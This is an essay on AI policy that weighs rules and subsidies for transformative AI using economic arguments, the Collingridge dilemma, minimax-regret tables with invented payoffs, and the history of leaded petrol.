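# Rules and subsidies for transformative AI: which ones policymakers may later regret, and how they change the speed and direction of development

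## Background: why governments influence the speed and direction of AI development

Governments have long influenced the speed and direction of technological development. They fund research, give tax relief to firms that invest, ban or tax harmful activities, and let courts make companies pay for harm. They are now using the same tools on artificial intelligence (AI), although nobody can foresee how it will develop. A ministry that subsidises data centres this year, or requires a licence for large models, is guessing what AI will be able to do in five years and who will benefit. Some of these guesses will turn out badly, and the policymakers who made them will wish they had chosen a different measure, a weaker one, or none at all.

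### Transformative AI, and the difference between rate and direction

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, in a much shorter time. Holden Karnofsky proposed a definition along these lines in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) start from his definition in *The Economics of Transformative AI* and note that it concerns AI's effects, whereas the more familiar term "artificial general intelligence" concerns what a system can do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they now count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 per cent a year, productivity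 would double in roughly 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

Others use different thresholds, such as output growth of 30 per cent a year, or machines doing 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the task measure is flawed because human tasks change with technology, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800.

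Defining transformative AI by its effects is awkward in a law. Growth figures arrive after the event, and the same economists concede that no single indicator will mark a sharp boundary. A statute therefore needs a trigger that an official can check at the time, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's results on a test.

The economy may also take a long time to transform after very capable AI is built. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference volume, summarises work by Benjamin Jones, who argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold innovation back even if machine intelligence were unlimited. If he is right, drug approval and building permits affect how quickly AI changes the economy, as do government policies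 towards AI companies.

The rate of innovation is how fast a technology improves or spreads. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, not only foreign nationals, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The order affected the rate of innovation by restricting access to the models, but it did not specify what kind of system the company should build next.

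The direction of innovation means which of several possible lines of development gets money and researchers. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) gives the example of intelligent assistants that make workers more productive, as opposed to systems that replace them. The same engineers could develop either at the same speed, but the effects on wages would be very different.

How soon any of this will matter is uncertain, but forecasts have moved much closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a general AI system that outperforms most people moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In June 2026 Anthropic's research division released internal data on models that have begun to help build their successors. A month later more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford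 Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns of a transformation larger than the industrial revolution. This evidence consists of forecasts, a company's own figures and a statement of opinion, and *We Must Act Now* says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years (Fortune, 2026).

### Why markets may get both wrong

Suppose a laboratory expects to earn 80 million dollars from a research programme that costs 100 million, while rivals and later inventors would gain another 60 million by copying the result or building on it. The laboratory drops the project, though society would have made a net gain of 40 million. The 60 million is a knowledge spillover, the benefit that others draw from research without paying the firm that did it. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) explains that firms commonly earn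 less from an invention than society gains, because the first inventor alone bears the fixed cost of early research and copying a known invention is easier than making it. The paper concludes that markets usually reward innovation too little.

AI may widen the gap in the production of information. In a model by Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, AI systems pass information on so well that people lose the incentive to produce original information.

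Rivalry has the opposite effect. Suppose two equally good laboratories compete for a market worth 100 to whichever enters first, and safety tests take time. An untested release causes expected damage of 70, of which the firm bears 10 and outsiders bear 60. If both laboratories test, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If only one skips the tests, it wins for certain and keeps 90, while the other gets nothing. If both skip, each can expect 45. Each laboratory therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. But when both skip, each expects 5 less than if both had tested, and outsiders bear the expected loss of 60. Racing can also lead to too much research, when several firms pay for the same discovery and only one can profit from it.

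The 60 in each example is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision and has no price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the AI race as a classic case and find it simultaneously among researchers who want to advance their careers, among laboratories, and among countries. The race among countries limits what a single legislature can do. A national law can slow the race between domestic laboratories, but it has little influence over foreign ones, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to speed up its own.

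However, more competition does not necessarily make firms less careful. Bryan and Teodoridis cite a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which firms care about both profit and morals. Fiercer competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to sell a safer but slightly worse product. But it also shrinks profits, so the firm gives up less by being scrupulous. Nobody can tell from theory alone which effect is larger for AI.

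Externalities also distort the direction of research, because firms pursue profit, which does not reflect all social costs and benefits. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, Daron Acemoglu expects firms to put too much effort into saving labour because they ignore the social benefit of the wages they stop paying. He expects them to give too little weight to misinformation and other political harms for the same reason. Because foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications) cost so much to create, a few rich companies will make most of these choices.

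Firms cannot charge for all the benefits of safety research, basic advances and features that help workers, which also distorts the direction of development. One answer is to do more of this work in universities, and Bryan and Teodoridis favour collaboration between universities and firms. But they add that academics have their own incentives. Scientists choose projects with journals, grants and reputations in mind, and they specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows, so public science does not automatically explore the paths that companies neglect.

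Some externalities may shrink without government intervention. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that companies competing to sell coding assistants may make their models easier to control because programmers want that. A rule written for today's uncontrollable models could then hinder better ones. Companies may plausibly fix faults that their customers notice, but they are much less likely to fix harms to people who never bought the product, which are the harms that justify policy.

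Governments have a reason to speed up AI development because of spillovers and a reason to slow it down because of racing, and both often apply to the same company in the same year. Whether AI as a whole moves too slowly or too fast therefore depends on the size of the two effects, and economists have built models that weigh them to find the best speed. Direction looks easier to influence, because a government can subsidise one line of work and tax another at the same time, but it has to know which line is better.

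### How the economists' research agenda frames the problem

The fullest list of open questions is in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), an NBER working paper that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2026. The paper names nine "Grand Challenges". Innovation, safety and the transition to the new economy bear most directly on the choice of rules and subsidies. The other six are economic growth, who gets the income, who holds decision-making power, how countries use their economic strength against each other, the quality of information, and what gives people's lives meaning.

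Discussions of AI and innovation focus mostly on how AI will affect research, and much less on how policy will affect AI. They cover which parts of scientific discovery machines can automate, where the bottlenecks are, and how much faster new ideas will come. The answers still matter for policy. If AI speeds up discovery in medicine or materials, the spillovers from AI research are larger than those from an ordinary product, which strengthens the case for subsidies. But the unpriced harm is also larger if AI speeds up the discovery of weapons.

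They frame safety as a problem of incentives. Wladawsky-Berger lists their questions: how the costs of safety compare with its economic benefits, what reasons developers have to build safe systems, and how market mechanisms could strengthen those reasons. The 2024 draft adds the question of under what conditions it would be rational to slow or stop development.

The transition to AI is a separate concern that the usual list of market failures does not cover well. Skills, organisations and institutions change more slowly than software. Even an AI system whose design harmed nobody could arrive faster than workers can retrain, and the authors ask how to limit the harm from that mismatch. They mention targeted retraining subsidies, grants for firms that reorganise, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

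These are all questions, and the related conference volume offers policy frameworks but no recommendations, because NBER guidelines prohibit them. Someone drafting a policy can use the questions to check for side effects. For example, a tax break may help innovation but make the transition worse.

### The instruments

The table sets out the main instruments. "Who pays" means who bears the cost at first, since firms can pass some of it on.

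| Instrument | What the government does | Acts mainly on | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research funding | Pays universities, public laboratories or firms for research, or gives them computing time | Rate; also direction where the funder picks the topic | Taxpayers |
| Tax credits for research | Lets firms subtract part of their research spending from their tax bill | Rate, because the firm picks the project | Taxpayers, through lost revenue |
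| Tax treatment of equipment | Lets firms write off chips and other equipment sooner | Rate, above all of construction and adoption | Taxpayers, largely because revenue arrives later |
| Purchases and prizes | Buys products with stated features, or rewards whoever reaches a stated goal | Direction | Taxpayers; contestants who fail to win a prize bear their own costs |
| Bans and licences | Forbids an activity or requires permission for it | Direction if they cover one use; rate if they cover all advanced models | Developers, and customers who go without |
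| Taxes on harmful activity | Charges for each unit of the activity | Direction if the tax follows the harm; rate if it falls on all computing | Developers and their customers; the treasury gains |
| Liability | Lets victims claim damages | Direction, towards safer designs; also rate where damages are heavy | Developers and their insurers, after the harm |
| Disclosure duties | Makes firms report test results, incidents or methods | Direction, usually weakly | Developers, in staff time and lost secrecy |

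The third column describes the typical case, and a measure can easily have a different effect from the one listed. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of a cap on model size, which a legislature might pass to slow down risky AI. They thought in 2024 that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align (to get to do what users intend). If so, the cap would also change the direction of research for the worse, by preventing work on the problem that worried the legislature.

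The last column matters for politics because a subsidy spreads its cost thinly over all taxpayers and gives a few firms a strong interest in keeping it. A rule burdens a few firms heavily and brings benefits that most people hardly notice. Subsidies are therefore probably easier to start than to stop.

The instruments also differ in when they take effect. A licence applies before a product reaches anyone, while liability applies after someone has been harmed. To choose between them, a government has to judge how much its officials can know in advance.

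### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) gives the classic account of why officials usually know too little about a technology when they have the most influence over it. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, the technology is already part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

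Early AI rules show how hard it is to foresee what will need regulating. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 ran to more than 100 pages, but Bryan and Teodoridis observe that the draft never used the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative", and that it put no constraint on agents that act independently. American state laws of the period were narrower. California legislated in 2018 on undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and Illinois in 2019 on AI that evaluates video interviews. Policymakers at the time worried chiefly about discrimination and surveillance, but by 2024 their main concern was generative AI.

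*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites generative AI as a case where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the technology widely. It also describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. Besides knowledge of the risks, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Political support often arrives last because it tends to follow visible harm.

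Subsidies run into the same dilemma as rules. A government can easily redesign a tax break for data centres before companies have built them. Ten years later, the tax break is harder to change because firms and towns depend on it, and research has settled into the direction it encouraged (economists call this path dependence).

Collingridge thought people could deal with the dilemma by making decisions that they can later reverse and correct. He put little trust in better prediction. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it, so his proposed response is less well known. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes up this response and adds that the dilemma results from human decisions and institutions, which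 people can change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) accepts flexible regulation as one way out but also defends studying a technology's possible futures early, an approach Collingridge doubted.

People who accept the dilemma still draw opposite conclusions from it. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because AI may give societies a few years to adapt, whereas steam and electricity gave them decades. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and would otherwise rely on liability afterwards. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a society can recover from the first serious harm. If it can, officials can learn by waiting while the harm remains bearable, and courts can make the developer pay. Otherwise, a claim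 for damages comes too late to help.

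## Setting out the possible mistakes and comparing them

Even if officials cannot tell whether a society would recover from the first serious harm, they can list how each measure might turn out badly and compare the losses. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a method for this. The method helps show which beliefs divide people who want to regulate AI early from people who want to wait, though it will not settle their argument.

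### Four kinds of mistake

A government can restrict something that was safe. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill with twelve co-sponsors, would ban companies from offering any AI companion to minors, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Companies would also have to freeze every user account until the user proved their age. If some of these chatbots help lonely teenagers, the law would take them away along with the harmful ones. The loss would be hard to measure, because nobody could identify the teenagers a chatbot would have helped.

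A government can also make the mistake of permitting something harmful. This often leaves victims whom journalists can interview, so officials probably hear more about the harms they have allowed than about the benefits they have prevented. However, a small harm to each of millions of people, such as slightly worse information, can go as unnoticed as a prevented benefit.

A subsidy can pay for activity that would have happened anyway. Suppose a state gives a company 100 million dollars towards a data centre, and the company invests 500 million. Without the money it would have invested 450 million. The state has paid 100 million for 50 million of extra investment, and the additionality (the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy) is 10 per cent. The subsidy still looks like a success because people see the whole data centre, including the part that would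 have been built anyway. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, expects this mistake from the grants and tax incentives that the White House favours for small businesses adopting AI, arguing that the technology "can—and will—succeed" without encouragement from Washington. The Alliance is a campaign group, and only measuring additionality could show whether it is right.

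Finally, a government can back the wrong line of development. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of British home heating, which may move largely to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the two. They also warn that some decisions reinforce themselves. If a government builds hydrogen pipes, more homes will burn hydrogen, and the choice will look right even if heat pumps would have been cheaper. The same could happen if a government subsidises one type of AI.

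A government that chooses to do nothing can still permit harm. With the same evidence, a regulator can usually make underregulation less likely only by making overregulation more likely, and vice versa. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on tests of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Tests that too readily find harm lead to overregulation, while those that too readily miss it lead to underregulation.

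### Regret and avoidable mistakes

In decision theory, regret is how much better the best available policy would have done than the one chosen, given what actually happened. An avoidable mistake is a choice that was worse than another based on the information officials had, or could easily have obtained, when they made it.

Regret and avoidable mistakes can occur separately. Suppose a ministry bans a type of model because good evidence indicates an 80 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, and the flaw turns out not to exist. The ministry has cause for regret, but it may well have decided correctly. Suppose another ministry approves a model without opening the test results that the developer sent, and by luck nothing goes wrong. It has no regret, but it made an avoidable mistake.

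People find these hard to keep apart afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that what happened was foreseeable all along. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. People investigating an AI accident will probably make a similar mistake, focusing on a memo that predicted it and paying little attention to the many that predicted accidents that never happened.

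The simplest protection is for officials to write down, when the measure passes, how likely they think each outcome is, what evidence they have and which alternatives they rejected. A later inquiry can then judge the decision by what officials knew at the time.

A premortem helps before the measure passes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique for business projects. The leader tells the team that the plan has failed, and everyone separately writes down reasons why. The team then reads out all the reasons and changes the plan to deal with the most plausible ones. For a law that makes AI companies report dangerous test results, the reasons might include these:

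- The agency received the reports but employed nobody who could interpret them.
- The dangerous model used less computing power than the law's threshold, so its developer did not have to report.
- The agency ordered a halt after thousands of people had downloaded the model.
- Small developers spent so much on reports that they sold themselves to large ones.

Klein cites a 1989 experiment in which people identified about 30 per cent more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had already happened. Finding more reasons may not lead to better laws, but a premortem, in which a team imagines that a law has failed and lists the reasons, takes only an afternoon. The team should also imagine that the law worked as planned but prevented something valuable, because no victim will come forward later to point that out.

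### The fear of regretting early rules

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, is among the best-known opponents of early, broad rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) defend "permissionless innovation", under which companies may try out new technologies by default and the government steps in only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Otherwise, "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later". They contrast this with the precautionary principle, meaning limiting or banning applications in advance for fear of the worst case.

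Their main precedent is the commercial internet of the 1990s. They believe early US policy on it shows how a government can address safety and welfare concerns without crushing a new industry. They also ask policymakers to be humble about forecasts, since predicted crises may never come.

In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Levine (2025) explains why he expects policymakers to regret AI rules. In the short run, a rule costs what the government spends on running it plus the output that firms give up. In the long run, the loss is the products that are never developed, which might include a life-saving drug or an early warning system for natural disasters. Nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved, so legislators tend to overlook them. Levine adds that broader rules do more economic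 damage because many industries use the same AI models. If a factory needed fresh approval whenever it altered a model or gave it a new task, the rule would slow the process that the model was meant to speed up.

Compliance costs also burden small firms most. Suppose a rule requires documents and audits that cost every developer 500,000 dollars a year. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a start-up with sales of 10 million dollars, but 0.0005 per cent for a company with sales of 100 billion. Thierer's 2025 testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". Levine makes the same complaint about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and warns that large firms may lobby for rules that keep rivals out.

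It is harder to establish how much innovation early rules prevent. Levine points out that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and only 3 are European, and that venture capital investment in US start-ups was 165 per cent greater than in European ones in 2023. He mainly blames European regulation. But American technology firms were far ahead before the EU had either its privacy law or its AI Act, and Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to rules. His count of state bills also needs care, because fewer than 100 of the more than 600 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 became law.

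Thierer and Cato both want some federal legislation. Thierer told the House that Congress should act promptly on a national framework, and in another submission he proposed a "learning period moratorium" to prevent premature regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also wants a single federal law that overrides the states' laws, because he considers a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So they would regret both adopting a broad rule too early and leaving the states to write fifty different ones.

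### The fear of regretting delay

Advocates of precaution start from harms that nobody can undo. A company can switch off a dangerous model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run it), other people will have made copies, and no order can recall them all.

They also expect the evidence to arrive too late, as the Collingridge dilemma implies, so they doubt that governments should wait for a compelling case before acting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments acquire the staff and powers to act early and scale up their response, and that they keep adjusting the rules as conditions change.

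*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses ozone depletion and global warming as precedents. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their predictions gave people a reason to look for it. Scientists who wanted to prevent the damage could not yet prove that it was coming, so a government that insisted on proof would have had to wait until it happened.

When researchers test a new drug, they commonly keep the old one unless the trial gives strong evidence that the new one is better. Manski objects that this convention treats the two possible errors, keeping a worse drug and switching to a worse one, unequally and ignores how much harm each would do. A legislature that waits for proof of harm before regulating AI does much the same, because it assumes a model is safe until strong evidence shows otherwise. Requiring developers to prove safety has the same fault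 in reverse, because it assumes a model is unsafe.

Fast growth shortens the time for gathering evidence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock note that epidemiologists in early 2020 thought COVID-19 was less of a problem than flu, and that the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for over a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. At that rate, an industry becomes about nine times larger in ten years. The solar example also supports Thierer, because the technology that experts underestimated was a useful one. Officials who underestimate how fast AI improves may underestimate its benefits as well as its dangers.

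Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, notes that the leaders of the major AI companies are calling for a slowdown and regulation. She argues that industries do not normally ask for rules or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, so the debate about whether government should act ought to be over. Levine's warning about lobbying suggests another explanation, since an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Both motives could be present in the same company, but a request for a rule that would delay the largest companies' own next models is better evidence of real concern than a request for one that only requires paperwork.

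Voters in the United States seem to lean towards precaution. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who wants stronger rules, cites polls in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly while 2 per cent think it is too slow. A government comparing outcomes needs to know how people weigh safety against speed, and the polls give some idea of this, though they don't show how dangerous AI is.

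Thierer and Levine describe precaution as requiring innovators to prove safety first, but many of its advocates ask for less. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* prioritises process rules, which help governments and researchers identify and study risks. Winter and Bullock want governments to build institutions now that could regulate later. The comparison should therefore include at least one option between a strict licence and no rule.

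### A minimax regret table

The following example has three options. The first is a strict licence, under which nobody may release an advanced model until officials approve it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sponsored by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is a real bill close to this. According to Reason, it would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before they deploy a model, and the department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough. Under the second option, developers must report test results and incidents, and the government could stop a model using reserve powers. The third option is to have no rule.

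This simplified comparison considers only two situations, one in which unregulated AI would do severe harm and one in which it would do mild harm. The payoffs are invented and represent everything society gains and loses from each option, on a single scale.

| Option | Payoff if harm is severe | Payoff if harm is mild | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
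| Strict licence | 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Reporting duty with powers in reserve | 25 | 90 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| No rule | −60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An option's regret in a given situation is the best payoff available in that situation minus the option's own payoff. The best payoff under severe harm is 40, from the licence, so the regret from having no rule is 40 − (−60) = 100. The best payoff under mild harm is 100, from no rule, so the regret from the licence is 100 − 50 = 50. In symbols, if w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in situation s, its regret is max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s), where the maximum is over all options d.

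Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is the reporting duty, with a largest regret of 15. It is not the best option in either situation, but it is close to the best in both.

A more cautious rule, maximin, ranks options only by their worst payoff. It leads to the licence, whose worst payoff is 40. Maximin can give strange results when one situation is terrible whatever the government does, because a tiny improvement in that situation then outweighs large gains everywhere else. Minimax regret avoids this because it counts only the part of a loss that a different choice would have prevented. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, also describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax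 regret as less so.

When Anderson and Zachary wrote, the system operator at National Grid, a British electricity company, used the rule each year, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which network reinforcement projects to start. Anderson and Zachary suggest that the rule appeals to public bodies partly because their decisions can make or ruin individual firms. A fixed procedure protects officials from suspicion of favouritism and means they do not have to defend a probability for every scenario.

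If officials do have a probability, they can compare average payoffs instead. Let p be the probability of severe harm. The expected values are then:

- Strict licence: 50 − 10p
- Reporting duty: 90 − 65p
- No rule: 100 − 160p

The reporting duty has a higher expected value than no rule when 95p exceeds 10, so when the probability of severe harm, p, is above about 10.5 per cent. The licence has a higher expected value than the reporting duty when 55p exceeds 40, so when p is above about 73 per cent. Between these two figures, expected value and minimax regret both favour the reporting duty, so people who put the danger at 15 per cent and people who put it at 70 per cent can vote for the same law.

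Average regret also sets a limit on what a government should pay for research. If severe harm has a probability of 20 per cent, the reporting duty has an average regret of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the government should pay at most 11 for a study that would establish which situation it is in before it chooses. A government that could have bought such a study for 1 but didn't has made an avoidable mistake, even if its law turns out well.

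### How the two sides would fill in the table

The reporting duty does well only if the reserve powers work in time. Suppose the evidence comes too late, as the advocates fear, and the harm is done while officials are still arguing about the reports and before anyone gives an order. The reporting duty's payoff under severe harm then falls from 25 to −50, and its largest regret rises from 15 to 90. The licence becomes the best option, with a largest regret of 50.

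The switch happens when the reporting duty yields less than −10 under severe harm. If the powers are worth 25 when they come in time and −50 when they come too late, their average value falls below −10 once officials expect them to come in time in fewer than about 53 per cent of cases. Governments have some evidence for estimating this percentage. Anthropic's response within hours to the US government's order of 2026 suggests that a government can stop a model quickly when a domestic company runs it. It is little evidence of how quickly a government could stop a model with published weights, or how soon officials would notice the harm.

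Thierer and the Cato Institute would change other numbers. They expect governments and courts to repair most harms after they happen, so having no rule might yield 20 under severe harm instead of −60. They also expect even a modest duty to burden small firms, so the reporting duty might yield 75 under mild harm instead of 90. With these changes, having no rule becomes the option with the smallest maximum regret.

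| Inputs (all invented) | Largest regret: licence | Largest regret: reporting duty | Largest regret: no rule | Best by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve powers come in time | 50 | 15 | 100 | No rule below 10.5%, reporting duty up to 73%, licence above |
| Reserve powers come too late | 50 | 90 | 100 | No rule below 33%, licence above |
| Harm is repairable and reporting is costly | 50 | 25 | 20 | No rule below 71%, licence above |

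The percentages are probabilities of severe harm. Each side can apply the same decision rule correctly and still reach a different policy, because they disagree about whether the harm can be repaired, whether officials can act in time, and how much rules cost firms. Evidence can narrow each of these disagreements. Past incidents show how long officials took to issue an effective order after the first report, and surveys of firms can measure compliance costs. The value of products that never appeared will remain the most uncertain number.

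Without such a comparison, people tend to argue about which future is coming. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two results of this kind of uncertainty. Either the parties cannot agree on their assumptions and do nothing, or they become overconfident and their plan fails when the future differs from what they expected.

A government can also use minimax regret to decide how to divide a fixed budget. Suppose it can fund two lines of AI safety research. Line A would yield between 20 and 60 if it received the whole budget, and line B between 10 and 90. If the government puts everything into A, its regret could be as high as 90 − 20 = 70. If it puts everything into B, its regret could be as high as 60 − 10 = 50. Manski shows that the rule leads to a split, with 70 / (70 + 50), or about 58 per cent, going to B. The largest possible regret then falls to about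 29. This assumes that results are proportional to funding, which is wrong for a project that achieves nothing until it is fully funded.

### Objections to minimax regret

The oldest objection is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a lobby group adds a crash programme to the first table, in which the government subsidises rapid deployment and waives all safety rules. Its payoff is 200 if harm is mild and −200 if harm is severe. Its largest regret is 240, so a government that minimises its largest regret will reject it. But adding it raises the best payoff under mild harm from 100 to 200, so the largest regrets are now 150 for the licence, 110 for the reporting duty and 100 for no rule. The government therefore switches from the reporting duty to no rule, even though the payoffs of both are unchanged.

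Anderson and Zachary prove that a suitable extra option can do this for any existing option that is the best in at least one situation, and they warn that firms bidding for contracts could exploit it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the weakness as well known, but it is not easy to remove. Anderson and Zachary also prove that a rule based on regret that ignores irrelevant options must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

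The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious fault in 1954. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that a planner should care about how a decision affects welfare, not whether the decision rule satisfies an appealing axiom. His reply is persuasive when the extra option is real. If a government could run the crash programme, refusing it means giving up a gain of 200, and leaving the programme out of the table would hide that loss. If no legislature would ever pass the programme, it does not belong in the table. Officials can limit the problem by settling the list of options before they enter any payoffs, and by checking whether removing a rejected option changes the choice.

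The answer can also depend on whether officials consider measures one at a time or together. In an example by Anderson and Zachary, leaving out a project leads to a regret of 0 in one scenario and 4 in another, while carrying it out leads to regrets of 3 and 0. A single project should go ahead, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for leaving it out. With two such projects, the largest regret is 8 for neither, 4 for one and 6 for both, so only one should go ahead. Two ministries working separately would adopt both. When several safety measures protect against the same danger, a government should therefore assess them together in one table.

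The choice of scenarios matters just as much. When officials choose a single number, such as a tax rate, at most two scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions, even if the table has twenty. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The person who proposes the most extreme scenario can then have more influence than the one with the best evidence. The table also leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of.

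Many economists' main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. In the first table, it leads to the reporting duty even if severe harm has a probability of only 1 per cent. Having no rule would then yield 98.4 on average and the reporting duty 89.35, so the government would give up about 9 to protect against something very unlikely. Defenders of minimax regret reply that for a new technology nobody can justify 1 per cent over 20 per cent, and that a made-up probability gives false precision.

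Minimax regret may also lead to lower average costs than one would expect. Anderson and Zachary compared it with choosing the option whose highest cost is lowest, which is equivalent to maximin. They used three options and two equally likely scenarios, with random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 under maximin and 0.3286 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. But this is a very simple test, and minimax regret would do worse if one scenario were much more likely than the other.

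Officials can also partly answer the objection by agreeing on a range for the probability of severe harm, say 5 to 30 per cent, even if they do not know the exact figure. They can then calculate each option's average regret at both ends of the range and choose the option whose higher figure is lowest. In the first table the higher figures are 47.5 for the licence, 11.5 for the reporting duty and 30 for no rule, so the reporting duty is still best. If the reserve powers come too late, the figures are 47.5, 34 and 30, and the best choice is no rule instead of the licence. The licence becomes the best choice again only if the upper end of the range is above 47.5 per cent. Advocates of a strict licence who accept these payoffs would therefore have to show that severe harm could be about as likely as not.

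## What earlier technologies show about rules and subsidies that were later regretted

The choice between a licence, a reporting duty and no rule depends heavily on whether officials act in time, and on whether society can repair the harm if they don't. Earlier technologies offer some evidence on both. Governments allowed leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons and later withdrew their permission. Government support helped light-water reactors and diesel cars overtake their rivals. People still disagree about the 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, and about Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

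### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, discovered in December 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The company needed no permit to sell it, so the US government made its main decision two years later, when it considered whether to stop the sales.

By then it had plenty of warnings. Doctors had long known that lead poisons workers, and Midgley and his colleagues had symptoms of lead poisoning themselves, according to EBSCO. In October 1922 a chemistry professor warned the Public Health Service of a serious danger to the public. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* reports that around 1924 the additive killed six workers at a Standard Oil plant and 11 more at General Motors and DuPont plants. Some cities and states banned the fuel.

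The Public Health Service held an open hearing in May 1925. The programme in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering, Midgley's superior, as the speaker on the additive's history. Frank Howard of Standard Oil argued that the additive could not hurt the average person because petrol diluted it more than 1,000 to one. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician, answered that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, according to Scroll.in. An expert committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but asked for longer studies because slow poisoning might take years to appear. The government left most of that research to the industry.

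*Ethyl lead gas history* describes how companies financed friendly scientists and falsely claimed that there was no alternative to lead for stopping engine knock. Ethanol also worked. The United States had lifted its tax on industrial alcohol in 1906, partly to encourage its use as fuel, according to Environmental History's *Timeline*. But stopping knock took far more ethanol than lead, and General Motors could not patent ethanol.

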